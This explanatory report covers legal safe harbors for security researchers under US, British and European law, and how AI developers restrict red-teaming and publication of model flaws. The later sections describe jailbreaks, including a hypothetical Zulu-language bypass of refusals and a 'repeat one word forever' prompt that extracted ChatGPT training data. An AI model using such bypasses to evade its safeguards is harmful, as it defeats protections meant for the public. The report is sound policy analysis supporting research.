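Renewal is now fairly easy, but someone still has to request it. In August, *Policy Pulse* urged readers to file before the deadline or lose the exemption. A permanent rule would remove the need to file and would suit a laboratory planning five years of work. But the regular reviews gave researchers a chance to get the 2015 restrictions removed without waiting for Congress to amend the statute.

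### Van Buren's gates

The student's second step, opening the stranger's record, may count as access "without authorization" under the CFAA. In the leading case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant named Nathan Van Buren took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login but had no police reason for the search. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by using it for a forbidden purpose.

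The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by entering permitted parts for a bad reason. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Under the government's reading, an employee who checked sports results on a work computer might have committed a federal crime.

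The decision helps a researcher who has an ordinary account and breaks a rule about how to use it. It may not help the bicycle student, because the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract or policy can too. The server had no barrier and responded when the student sent another number. But the company would say that its terms made other customers' records off limits, and that any user would have known this without reading them.

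An earlier prosecution raised much the same issue. Andrew Auernheimer and a partner collected about 114,000 email addresses by sending different identification numbers to an AT&T website. A jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether requesting someone else's data from an unprotected server was a crime.

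Handing the job to software would not solve the student's problem. In August 2026, *Policy Pulse* reports, a federal appeals court considered Amazon's complaint against Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on users' behalf. The judges thought the user, not the toolmaker, was accessing Amazon's site. The ruling concerned only a preliminary order, but it suggests that a student who tells an AI agent to try other customers' numbers is responsible for the access.

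### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department has answered part of what the Court left open. Since May 2022, it has directed federal prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research.

The department took its definition largely from the DMCA exemption. Good-faith research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and using the results primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, more secure. The department added online services, which matters a great deal to the student, and did not require the owner's permission. Its example of bad faith was looking for flaws in order to extort the owner.

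The student opened one record, stopped and told the company, which fits this description well. If the student had downloaded 10,000 records to make the report more impressive, it would be harder to argue that the method avoided harm. Publishing after 90 days also seems to fit, if the purpose is to warn customers.

The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, though. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a future attorney general can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, such as the one who took four months to drop the case against the Missouri journalist, and it does not stop a company from suing under the same statute.

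Leonard Bailey, a Justice Department lawyer who helped bring about the change, said in a talk quoted by *Policy Pulse* that the department had never wanted to bring such cases. If so, the policy may have altered few charging decisions, and it would mainly help nervous researchers and their lawyers by giving them a written policy to cite.

In 2024 a British minister, Lord Sharpe, cited the American policy as a reason not to rush into legislation. He told the House of Lords that most of Britain's close partners relied on guidance for prosecutors and had no defence written into law (Parallel Parliament, *Computer Systems*, 2024). John Child, a professor of criminal law at the University of Birmingham, took the opposite view before a committee of MPs in February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026). When an MP asked whether reform was needed if prosecutors would never think it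 right to charge helpful researchers, Child replied that hardly anyone was complaining about the number of prosecutions. He said the harm comes from the work being a crime at all, because a firm then has trouble buying insurance for it and will not want to send the authorities an itemised record of its own offences.

### A company's promise, line by line

The bicycle company can remove more of the student's risk than the Justice Department can, because it can give permission. Suppose its vulnerability disclosure policy includes this invented clause, which combines promises found in many real ones:

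> If you try in good faith to follow this policy, we authorize you to test. We will not sue you or report you to the police for that testing, even if you break a rule by accident. Our terms of use do not apply where they conflict with this policy. We will not make a claim against you for bypassing our technical protections. If anyone else takes action against you, we will confirm that we authorized your work.

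The opening words protect an honest attempt to comply, even an imperfect one. *Policy Pulse* notes that the model clause in the July guidance from CISA and its partners also requires a "good-faith effort to comply". But the student has to know what the policy covers. If it lists the company's website but not its app, the student was never covered.

"You have our authorization" is probably the most useful phrase in a safe harbor clause. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorized access, so permission removes the basis of the offence. If a company only promised not to sue, the access would still be unauthorized, and a prosecutor could bring charges.

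The second sentence binds only the company, not its customers, such as the stranger whose journeys the student saw. The third deals with contract law, the risk that the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed raised most often. The fourth deals with section 1201, but only for locks and software that belong to the company. If the app contains a map program from another firm, that firm keeps its own rights.

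The last sentence offers evidence, but not a legal defence or money for a lawyer. That evidence would help if, say, the business that hosts the bicycle company's server reported the student to the police. But the host might still have a claim, because the company cannot authorize access to machines that it has no right to open to others.

None of the five sentences covers publication. Elsewhere in the policy, the company could require the student not to publish without its permission, as many bug bounties do. A student who published anyway might lose the protection and any reward. The clause also doesn't protect people who test companies that haven't written one.

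### Drafts in Britain and Latvia

A statute can protect a researcher even if the company objects. Britain has been considering such a law for years. Section 1 of its Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime regardless of motive, so the bicycle student would probably be guilty there.

Ministers accept that this is a problem. In March 2026 the government told the Lords that it was preparing a limited defence for "trusted" researchers and had briefed more than 100 companies and experts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's legislative plans, put the reform in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

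*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article in The Record, describes the proposed defence based on accounts from people who had seen the proposals. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use it. Officials put their number at about 300, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector. They could scan systems connected to the internet but would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without checking that it was real. They would also have to do the testing themselves, so they couldn't supervise a junior colleague doing it, and it is unclear whether they could use AI agents.

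This seems unlikely to produce many useful reports. Companies routinely want proof before they act, and maintainers who already receive more reports than they can check have even less use for unconfirmed ones. Firms such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside Britain. A minister had told MPs in February that a workable defence must be "broad enough to apply economy-wide" (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026), but he was talking about which systems researchers could test, not how many researchers would qualify.

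The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be wider. The proposal had not become law by July, when peers debating a separate cybersecurity bill again called for reform, according to *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* from the CyberUp Campaign, which supports the change.

Latvia's Ministry of Defence published draft rules on 29 July 2026 and took comments until 28 August. Under them, anyone could look for flaws in the systems of essential and important service providers and critical infrastructure operators, without accreditation or permission. An organisation receiving a report would have to fix the flaw and tell the national authority, and it could not use the terms of a bounty program to take away the researcher's rights.

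One weakness *Policy Pulse* found in the draft's wording is that protection depends largely on what happens to the system. The researcher must not overburden it or endanger its data or operation, and the draft does not mention intent. A careful student who crashes a clinic's old booking server with one harmless-looking request could therefore lose the protection. The ministry's explanatory notes add that any doubt counts in favour of the organisation. This is understandable from the clinic's point of view, since its patients miss their appointments whatever the student intended. As a compromise, *Policy Pulse* suggests adding a test of intent and treating harm to the system as evidence against the researcher that the researcher can rebut.

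The draft's second weakness is that it leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged. According to the notes, research within the rules would not count as the crime of arbitrary access, but they do not bind a prosecutor or a court. A month before the draft appeared, Latvian police had opened criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company.

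### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium has had a law protecting unsolicited research since February 2023 and moved it into its main cybersecurity act in 2024. The researcher must not intend to defraud or cause harm, and may do only what is necessary to show that the flaw exists. The researcher must send both the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium a short notice within 24 hours of the discovery and a full report within 72 hours. Testing some systems, including those of the police and the intelligence services, still requires written permission.

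Portugal added a similar provision to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It excludes researchers who seek a financial benefit beyond their normal pay and bans methods such as phishing, installing malware and overloading a service. Researchers must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep any data confidential, and delete it within ten days of the repair.

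The bicycle student would fare very differently in the four countries.

| Law or proposal | Who can rely on it | Checking that the flaw is real | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK proposal, as reported in May 2026 | About 300 accredited British nationals | Forbidden | No protection |
| Latvian draft, July 2026 | Anyone, but only for regulated organisations' systems | Permitted, but not using the flaw to test its impact | Probably none, since a bicycle-hire firm may well fall outside the regulated group |
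| Belgium | Anyone with no intent to defraud or harm | Permitted as far as necessary | Protection, if the national centre also hears within 24 hours |
| Portugal | Anyone not seeking extra financial gain | Permitted as far as necessary | Protection, if the national centre also hears immediately |

In Belgium and Portugal, the student must report to the national centre as well as email the company to be protected. An amateur who has never heard of the centre could do everything else correctly and still be unprotected. The protection also doesn't cover offences under another country's law, so if the bicycle company and its server are in Britain, a Belgian student may still have committed a British offence.

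Belgium's law also bars researchers from publishing without the national centre's agreement, a restriction that bears directly on the dispute between Schneier and Culp. The student could therefore test safely but could not credibly set a 90-day deadline, because a public agency would decide whether to publish. An agency has less reason than a vendor to hide an embarrassing flaw, and it can press the vendor to repair it. Still, if the agency puts caution first, customers may wait as long as they did when CERT let vendors take their time. In February, British opposition MPs proposed an even narrower definition of ethical research, which would have covered only findings shared with the people responsible for the system's security. The American protections are weaker or less permanent, but neither the DMCA exemption nor the Justice Department's policy requires anyone's consent to publication.

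Compulsory reporting also depends on researchers trusting what the agency does with their reports. A draft German law from July 2026 would have the country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, pass details of flaws, including zero-days, to the foreign intelligence service, according to press accounts summarised in *Policy Pulse*. A researcher who expected that might prefer not to report a flaw to anyone.

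### Would criminals claim good faith?

Patrick Vallance, Britain's science minister, gave the main objection to wide safe harbors in January 2025, when he rejected an amendment that would have protected access to computer systems in the public interest. He had recommended a similar reform as the government's chief scientific adviser. Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws* (2025) reports that he told the Lords the police were worried about criminals breaking into systems under the pretext of looking for flaws. Investigators would then have to work out whether each intruder had served the public interest. Lord Fuller warned of a "hacker's charter" in a March 2026 debate.

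The worry is reasonable, because research and criminal hacking can look the same at first. If the police catch someone inside a company's network before anything is stolen, current British law requires them to prove only that the person knew the access was unauthorized. With a broad defence, they might also have to investigate the person's motives, perhaps with little evidence beyond a laptop and the person's own account.

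Child answered that Parliament can make the defendant prove the defence and can set an objective standard for the public interest. He thought it "almost ridiculous" that real criminals could meet that standard. He also pointed out that most attackers are abroad and that British courts try very few of them, so the present law does less to stop attacks than its breadth suggests. He thought more research in Britain would give the authorities better information for catching the rest.

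A reversed burden of proof helps at trial but saves the police little work beforehand. Belgium's reporting deadline may save them more, because a thief who steals quietly will have sent no report, and one who sends a report as an alibi reveals the flaw to the victim. Someone could still copy a customer database before reporting the flaw, but the server's logs may show whether the intruder opened one record or all of them. Taking them all would go beyond what the law permits, and using the data for fraud or blackmail would be a further crime.

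There is little evidence yet on how often criminals try this. British industry groups told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported that those rules make it harder to prosecute criminals. This is somewhat reassuring, but the groups are campaigning for reform and cite only an absence of complaints. Germany is also an odd example of a less restrictive country, since its courts convicted the programmer who found Modern Solution's exposed database.

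Well-meaning beginners may be a more realistic danger than criminals who would misuse a wider legal defence. Such a defence would encourage more beginners to test systems they don't understand, including some that run hospitals, so it is reasonable for the British government to ask for evidence of skill. The CyberUp Campaign partly agrees. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) describes the framework the campaign promotes as having four pillars. The framework considers competence, intent, proportionality and the balance of harm and benefit.

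But being certified is not the same as being competent. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that tying the defence to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". An accredited tester who overloads a hospital's server does more damage than a student who looks at one bicycle customer's record. Limits on methods, like Portugal's, would apply to both. Under the British proposal, the student would have no defence, and emailing the company about the flaw would also mean admitting the offence.

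## How do AI developers restrict research and publication on their systems' flaws?

The bicycle student could read the app's code on their own phone, but researchers can rarely inspect the most capable AI models this way, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them on their own servers. Anyone who wants to test one needs an account, which the company can close.

An AI flaw is any condition in an AI system that leads to harmful or unintended behavior. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has one, even if nobody can break into the servers it runs on. Testing for such a flaw can look exactly like misuse. Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a chatbot refuses to explain in English how to make a poison but will explain it in Zulu. The obvious way to check is to ask in Zulu. Researchers call a trick that gets a model past its safety rules a jailbreak. The company sees only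 the request, so it can't tell whether it came from a researcher or a poisoner.

### Terms that forbid the test

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven AI companies. A usage policy typically lists what users may not do with a model, and the terms of service make breaking that policy a breach of contract. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited many of the methods outsiders had already used to find flaws, including jailbreaks. A company could close the account of a user who broke the terms, or even sue.

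Most of the 23 authors test AI systems themselves, so they were arguing for their own freedom to work. They accepted that the companies had written these terms to deter malicious users, and that OpenAI's enforcement against researchers was often lax. But they objected that researchers couldn't tell in advance which tests a company would tolerate.

Such terms still exist. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards to get harmful output unless Anthropic has authorized it. The student could therefore ask for permission. But Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that most software companies either refused such requests or never gave a clear answer, and an AI company with a billion users may find it even harder to consider each request.

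Some terms protect the company from lawsuits more than they protect the public from misuse. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning seems fair for someone selling pirated pictures, but a researcher testing whether the model copies film stills also has to ask it for some. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the user brought the model's output into a lawsuit over intellectual property.

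A company can also call testing an attack after the results are used in court. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it quoted answers from OpenAI's product that reproduced *Times* articles. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims in the suit, alleging that the newspaper had hacked the product to get those answers. Longpre and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers face real legal risk, although the *Times* was a litigant, not an independent tester.

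Researchers have more freedom with a model they can download, such as Llama 2, because they can run it on their own computers without an account that Meta could suspend. Longpre and colleagues found that much outside research was on Llama for this reason, or on ChatGPT because so many people used it. The models outsiders test most are therefore not necessarily the ones most likely to have serious flaws.

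### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so readers can't judge whether the suspensions were justified.

The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who showed that Midjourney had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation and gave no refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

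Tim Boucher, who works in online trust and safety, gives an account similar to Southen's. He says an AI service banned him for discovering and disclosing flaws such as bias and harmful content. This is only his side of the story, and he wrote it in support of a change in the law that would have helped him.

Longpre and colleagues could find an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave affected users any justification for enforcing the rules. A suspension can disrupt much more of a researcher's work than one experiment, because every other project that needs the same account also stops.

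A company can also obstruct a test without closing the tester's account. In a letter to the US Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for researchers, listed filters that block certain prompts, limits on how much an account may use the model, and restrictions on what the user can see of its output. These measures have ordinary purposes, such as preventing abuse and sharing out computing power, but they can also make rare flaws very hard to find. If a jailbreak works once in 500 attempts, a tester needs about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. With a limit of 100 prompts a day, that takes 15 days.

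Longpre et al. also asked one another and their colleagues how these risks affected their work. Some researchers chose milder tests than they thought the problem deserved, such as studying text when images would have revealed more. Others shared their results only with close contacts or published them late. Longpre et al. admit that the sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred entirely.

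### Confidentiality in exchange for access

Developers also invite outsiders to test their models, often before release. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network by application and decides which of them to use on each project, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026). Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. When OpenAI announced the network in 2023, it told applicants that they could keep publishing their own research, but that projects for the network would often be under non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely.

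A company understandably wants red-teamers to keep their findings about an unreleased product confidential. The agreement is harder to defend after the release, when millions of people are using a model that a red-teamer may know to be flawed. If the company publishes a summary of the testing that omits the worst result, the agreement bars the red-teamer, who is best placed to correct the summary, from doing so.

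Bug bounties for AI flaws can restrict disclosure just as strictly. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Few people would want a working prompt published online, but the ban on disclosing findings would also stop a successful tester from saying that the safeguards had failed.

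Anthropic's disclosure policy, which Johnson quotes, covers vulnerabilities in the company's systems. The company tells researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw without notice, and to do no more than is needed to prove it exists. It says these rules are meant to prevent harm to its services and customers. It also says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants "only to coordinate on the timing". This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. As with software, much depends on what a researcher may do if the two sides cannot agree on a date.

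### A right to approve outsiders' reports

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR said in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had given it sensitive information for the evaluation. It added that this requirement did not apply to the other reports on its website.

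In return for accepting OpenAI's conditions, METR could see the model's reasoning as well as its final answers, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. An evaluator who refuses all conditions may have to use an ordinary customer's account, which provides much less information. OpenAI also had a good reason to check that METR's report did not reveal technical secrets.

That reason explains a review by engineers or lawyers better than one by communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's public image. A company with a right of approval can remove an embarrassing sentence as easily as a confidential one. METR helped by disclosing the condition, so readers could take it into account.

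### Review of staff papers

A company's own researchers usually know more about its models than any outsider, and they need permission to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made this permission harder to get. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. The aim was to keep a competitive advantage. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

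Most of the concern was about ordinary science, such as new methods that rivals could copy, but some of the papers were about flaws. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

A former DeepMind employee told the *Financial Times* that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act against OpenAI. Someone close to DeepMind replied that it did not block papers about security flaws and regularly published them after giving the affected company time to fix them. A 2023 case offers some support for this reply. A team that included DeepMind researchers found that ChatGPT would reveal parts of its training data if asked to repeat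 one word forever. They told OpenAI in August and published about 90 days later. Both accounts could be true, since DeepMind may usually publish such papers but have blocked one for diplomatic reasons.

Google had faced a similar dispute in 2020 over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research, including ways to make models more energy-efficient, and that reviewers had received it one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Gebru objected to the process and lost her job. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

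Dean objected to the paper's quality, which any laboratory may reasonably check, but academic reviewers also assessed the paper and accepted it. A laboratory is not really reviewing quality if it approves weak papers that praise its products and blocks weak papers that criticize them. To tell whether this happens, outsiders would need to see both the favorable and the critical papers that were rejected, and these stay inside the company.

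### Misuse, trade secrets and embarrassment

Developers give two respectable reasons for these restrictions: preventing misuse and protecting trade secrets. Critics suspect that they also want to avoid embarrassment. The three reasons are easy to confuse because withholding the same information can serve all of them, but they justify keeping different things secret.

To prevent misuse, a company needs to hide whatever would help someone cause harm. In the student's case, this is the exact request in Zulu and perhaps, for a time, the fact that Zulu works at all, since Madhavapeddy's experiment with OCaml suggests that a hint can be enough. The company does not need to hide that its safeguards are weaker in some languages, and it no longer needs to hide the other details once the trick stops working.

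A trade secret is something that competitors could use, such as a training method or an unreleased product. DeepMind's six-month embargo is suited to protecting such secrets, because a new method loses much of its commercial value as rivals discover it for themselves. But anyone with an account can see a chatbot's answers, so a collection of bad answers is hard to describe as a trade secret, even if competitors would welcome its publication.

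Embarrassment is the motive for withholding results that would help neither criminals nor rival engineers but might put off customers. The clearest example in the DeepMind report is the research showing that Google's own models performed poorly. DeepMind could reply that such a paper would reveal what its staff were working on. That might explain removing a paragraph or waiting some months, but not withholding the comparison itself.

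One way to tell these reasons apart is to offer the company a version of the paper without the dangerous details. Volkswagen was willing to accept a paper on its car keys that left out the encryption method, which suggests that it did care about theft. A company that still objects after the author removes the prompt and technical secrets is probably worried about its reputation. The test does not work if the details are the whole finding, and researchers may refuse to remove them for good scientific reasons, as Garcia's team did.

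### Two safe harbors

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. The first, a legal safe harbor, is much like the bicycle company's clause but, unlike most such clauses, would cover any harmful or unwanted output as well as security flaws. The second, which the paper calls a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to suspend accounts for this research.

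The student needs the company to promise both to leave the student's account open during testing and not to sue over the results, because neither promise includes the other. A company that has only agreed not to sue, for example, could still close the account on the second day of testing.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promises would protect anyone who followed these rules, whether or not they held a university post.

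Several companies already had a safe harbor for security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change. The company would be judging a dispute in which it had an interest, and it could wait to see the findings before deciding. A researcher might follow every rule and still lose the protection because the findings embarrassed the company. Even if this never happened, a cautious researcher would have to allow for the possibility.

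The companies' best reply is that someone has to decide quickly whether to suspend an account. If a user suddenly starts asking for nerve-agent recipes in twelve languages, the company can't leave the account open for weeks while a committee considers whether the user is a scientist. A poisoner would also claim to be doing research, as British ministers feared hackers would.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and give them access through keys the company can trace. The institution would answer for any misuse by researchers it had approved. Meta already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts first, as long as it offered a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers, and restored the accounts of genuine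 researchers.

Vetting researchers in advance is safer for the company but could leave out people without an institution behind them, such as Southen. The company might also choose only a few friendly partners. Anyone can appeal, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

Neither promise protects a researcher from prosecution. In some countries it is illegal to generate certain images, even to show that a model can produce them. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to specify what testers may do in such cases, because companies cannot exempt them from the law.

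OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The safe harbor's scope remained unclear, and the second phrase would not obviously cover an artist. Still, the change showed that a large developer could expand its safe harbor without a new law.

### Flaws that several models share

Many jailbreaks work on models from more than one company. If the Zulu trick works on five companies' chatbots and the student tells only one company, the other four chatbots stay exposed. The student could write to all five companies, but each may have its own form and its own definition of a flaw. A company may also reject the report because it accepts only security vulnerabilities.

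Longpre, Klyman and colleagues addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written with specialists in software security and law. They proposed a standard flaw report that identifies the system and its version, explains how to reproduce the behavior and names the policy it violates. These details matter more than for the invoice program, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the company may update the model overnight.

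The paper also called on companies to open disclosure programs for all kinds of flaws, with legal safe harbors. It proposed a shared channel that would pass each report to every developer and other organisation the flaw might affect, roughly as CERT/CC does for software vendors.

The risk of leaks would also be much the same, and here the recipients would include direct competitors. The number of reports may be a bigger problem, because far more people can find a bad answer from a chatbot than a memory error in a router. A standard form helps staff sort the reports, but they still have to decide whether a single rude reply in Zulu reflects a flaw or happened by chance.

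### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if third parties make claims against them. The company can then display a banner on its HackerOne profile so researchers see the promise before starting work.

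Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who makes a chatbot produce racist answers, for example, may not be testing a security flaw. HackerOne had asked the department to explain how its policy applied to AI, but it had not done so. The framework was an attempt to fill that gap by contract.

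Johnson's article on the launch doesn't name any company that had adopted the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have mostly kept tighter control over their own research programs, had not answered his request for comment by the time the article was published. HackerOne also has a commercial interest, since more legal testing brings its platform more business.

The framework standardizes the legal promise, so researchers don't have to interpret a different clause for each company. The commitments Johnson describes concern lawsuits, but Southen's problem was a closed account. The word "authorized" also lets each company decide what people may test, so a company could display the banner while authorizing research only on its login page.

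### The exemption the Copyright Office refused

Researchers also sought an exemption through the DMCA rulemaking that protects other security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI systems to look for bias, and share their methods and results. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) describes the proposal as covering "trustworthiness" research, including research on discriminatory or sexually explicit output.

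Senator Mark Warner supported the request, calling this research "essential to ensuring public safety and equity" in a letter quoted in Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*. IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* reported that opponents argued the proposal was too broad and rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record". They also accused supporters of trying to widen the existing security exemption too late in the proceeding. The Hacking Policy Council replied that the proposal covered only computer programs and people doing good-faith research, much like the exemptions already in force.

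The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. An exemption can remove liability only for bypassing a digital lock, and the Office concluded that such locks were not stopping the researchers. Suzy Wilson, its general counsel, told reporters that the obstacles were rules in the companies' terms of service or safety guidelines, according to IPWatchdog. An exemption would not have reopened Southen's account or stopped a company from suing him for breach of contract.

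Supporters of the exemption had argued that prompt filters, usage limits and restrictions on output were digital locks, and that researchers kept running into them. The Copyright Office refused the exemption, but its ruling still helped the supporters. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the final rule confirmed that common research techniques do not violate section 1201, as the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to do. If typing a cleverly worded request doesn't break a lock, researchers need no exemption to do it. Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also credits the ruling with reducing the legal risk.

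That protection is limited. The Office was explaining why it would not grant an exemption, and its reasoning doesn't cover every research technique. Breaking encryption to copy a model's hidden instructions, for example, is legally different from typing a prompt in Zulu. The ruling also doesn't affect contract law or the CFAA. Wilson said that the Office had not judged whether protecting the research was good policy, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might act.

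At least one newsletter has mistakenly listed an exemption for AI trustworthiness research among those in force. Such an exemption does not seem likely in 2027 either. The U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the current proposals into ten classes, which are now open for comment. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, counts 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions. The classes he describes cover captioning, disc players, smart televisions, video games and repair, not AI testing.

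The Office made one statement about AI in the current proceeding. In discussing the exemption for text and data mining, it agreed that researchers at non-profit institutions may bypass locks to compile training data for AI models. This helps people who want to build a model for academic research, but not those who want to test somebody else's.

### Duties towards outside evaluators

European rules on outside testing go further than anything in the US. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

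Under the code, a developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing such a model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After the release, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access for further testing, including to a version with fewer safeguards if one exists.

The code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use the findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would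 substantially increase a serious risk.

This amounts to both safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues wanted, with a disclosure deadline of about six weeks. The deadline has an exception for danger to the public, but not for embarrassment to the company. The developer still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, so the student with the Zulu prompt would have to apply and be accepted. The rule also covers only the most serious risks from the most powerful models, which leaves out much of the research on bias and copyright for which Boucher and Southen lost their accounts.

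California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent they used outside evaluators. It does not require them to use any, and it does not protect people who test a model without an invitation. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not to avoid embarrassment, and they must explain their reasons in general terms. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety plans and prompt incident reports, and it gives outside researchers no safe harbor.

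Employees have somewhat better protection. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former employees from the agreements.

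California now forbids developers to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Under the EU code, companies are not to retaliate against people who take information about serious risks to the authorities. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower law to reports of breaches of the Act.

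California's protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. An employee who knows that a chatbot gives bad medical advice might struggle to show that the danger is that large. A red-teamer hired for ten hours a year is probably not an employee, and may still be bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

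## Do the lessons of software disclosure carry over to AI safety findings?

People who want AI developers to accept outside reports have mostly proposed the process that software vendors eventually accepted, with private notice, a deadline and then publication. A deadline protects software users because the vendor can remove the flaw before attackers read about it. If nobody can remove an AI flaw, a 90-day deadline may only delay when attackers get the details.

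### Harms without a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe developed this objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), in response to a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics also drew on software security. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who reproduced GPT-2, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

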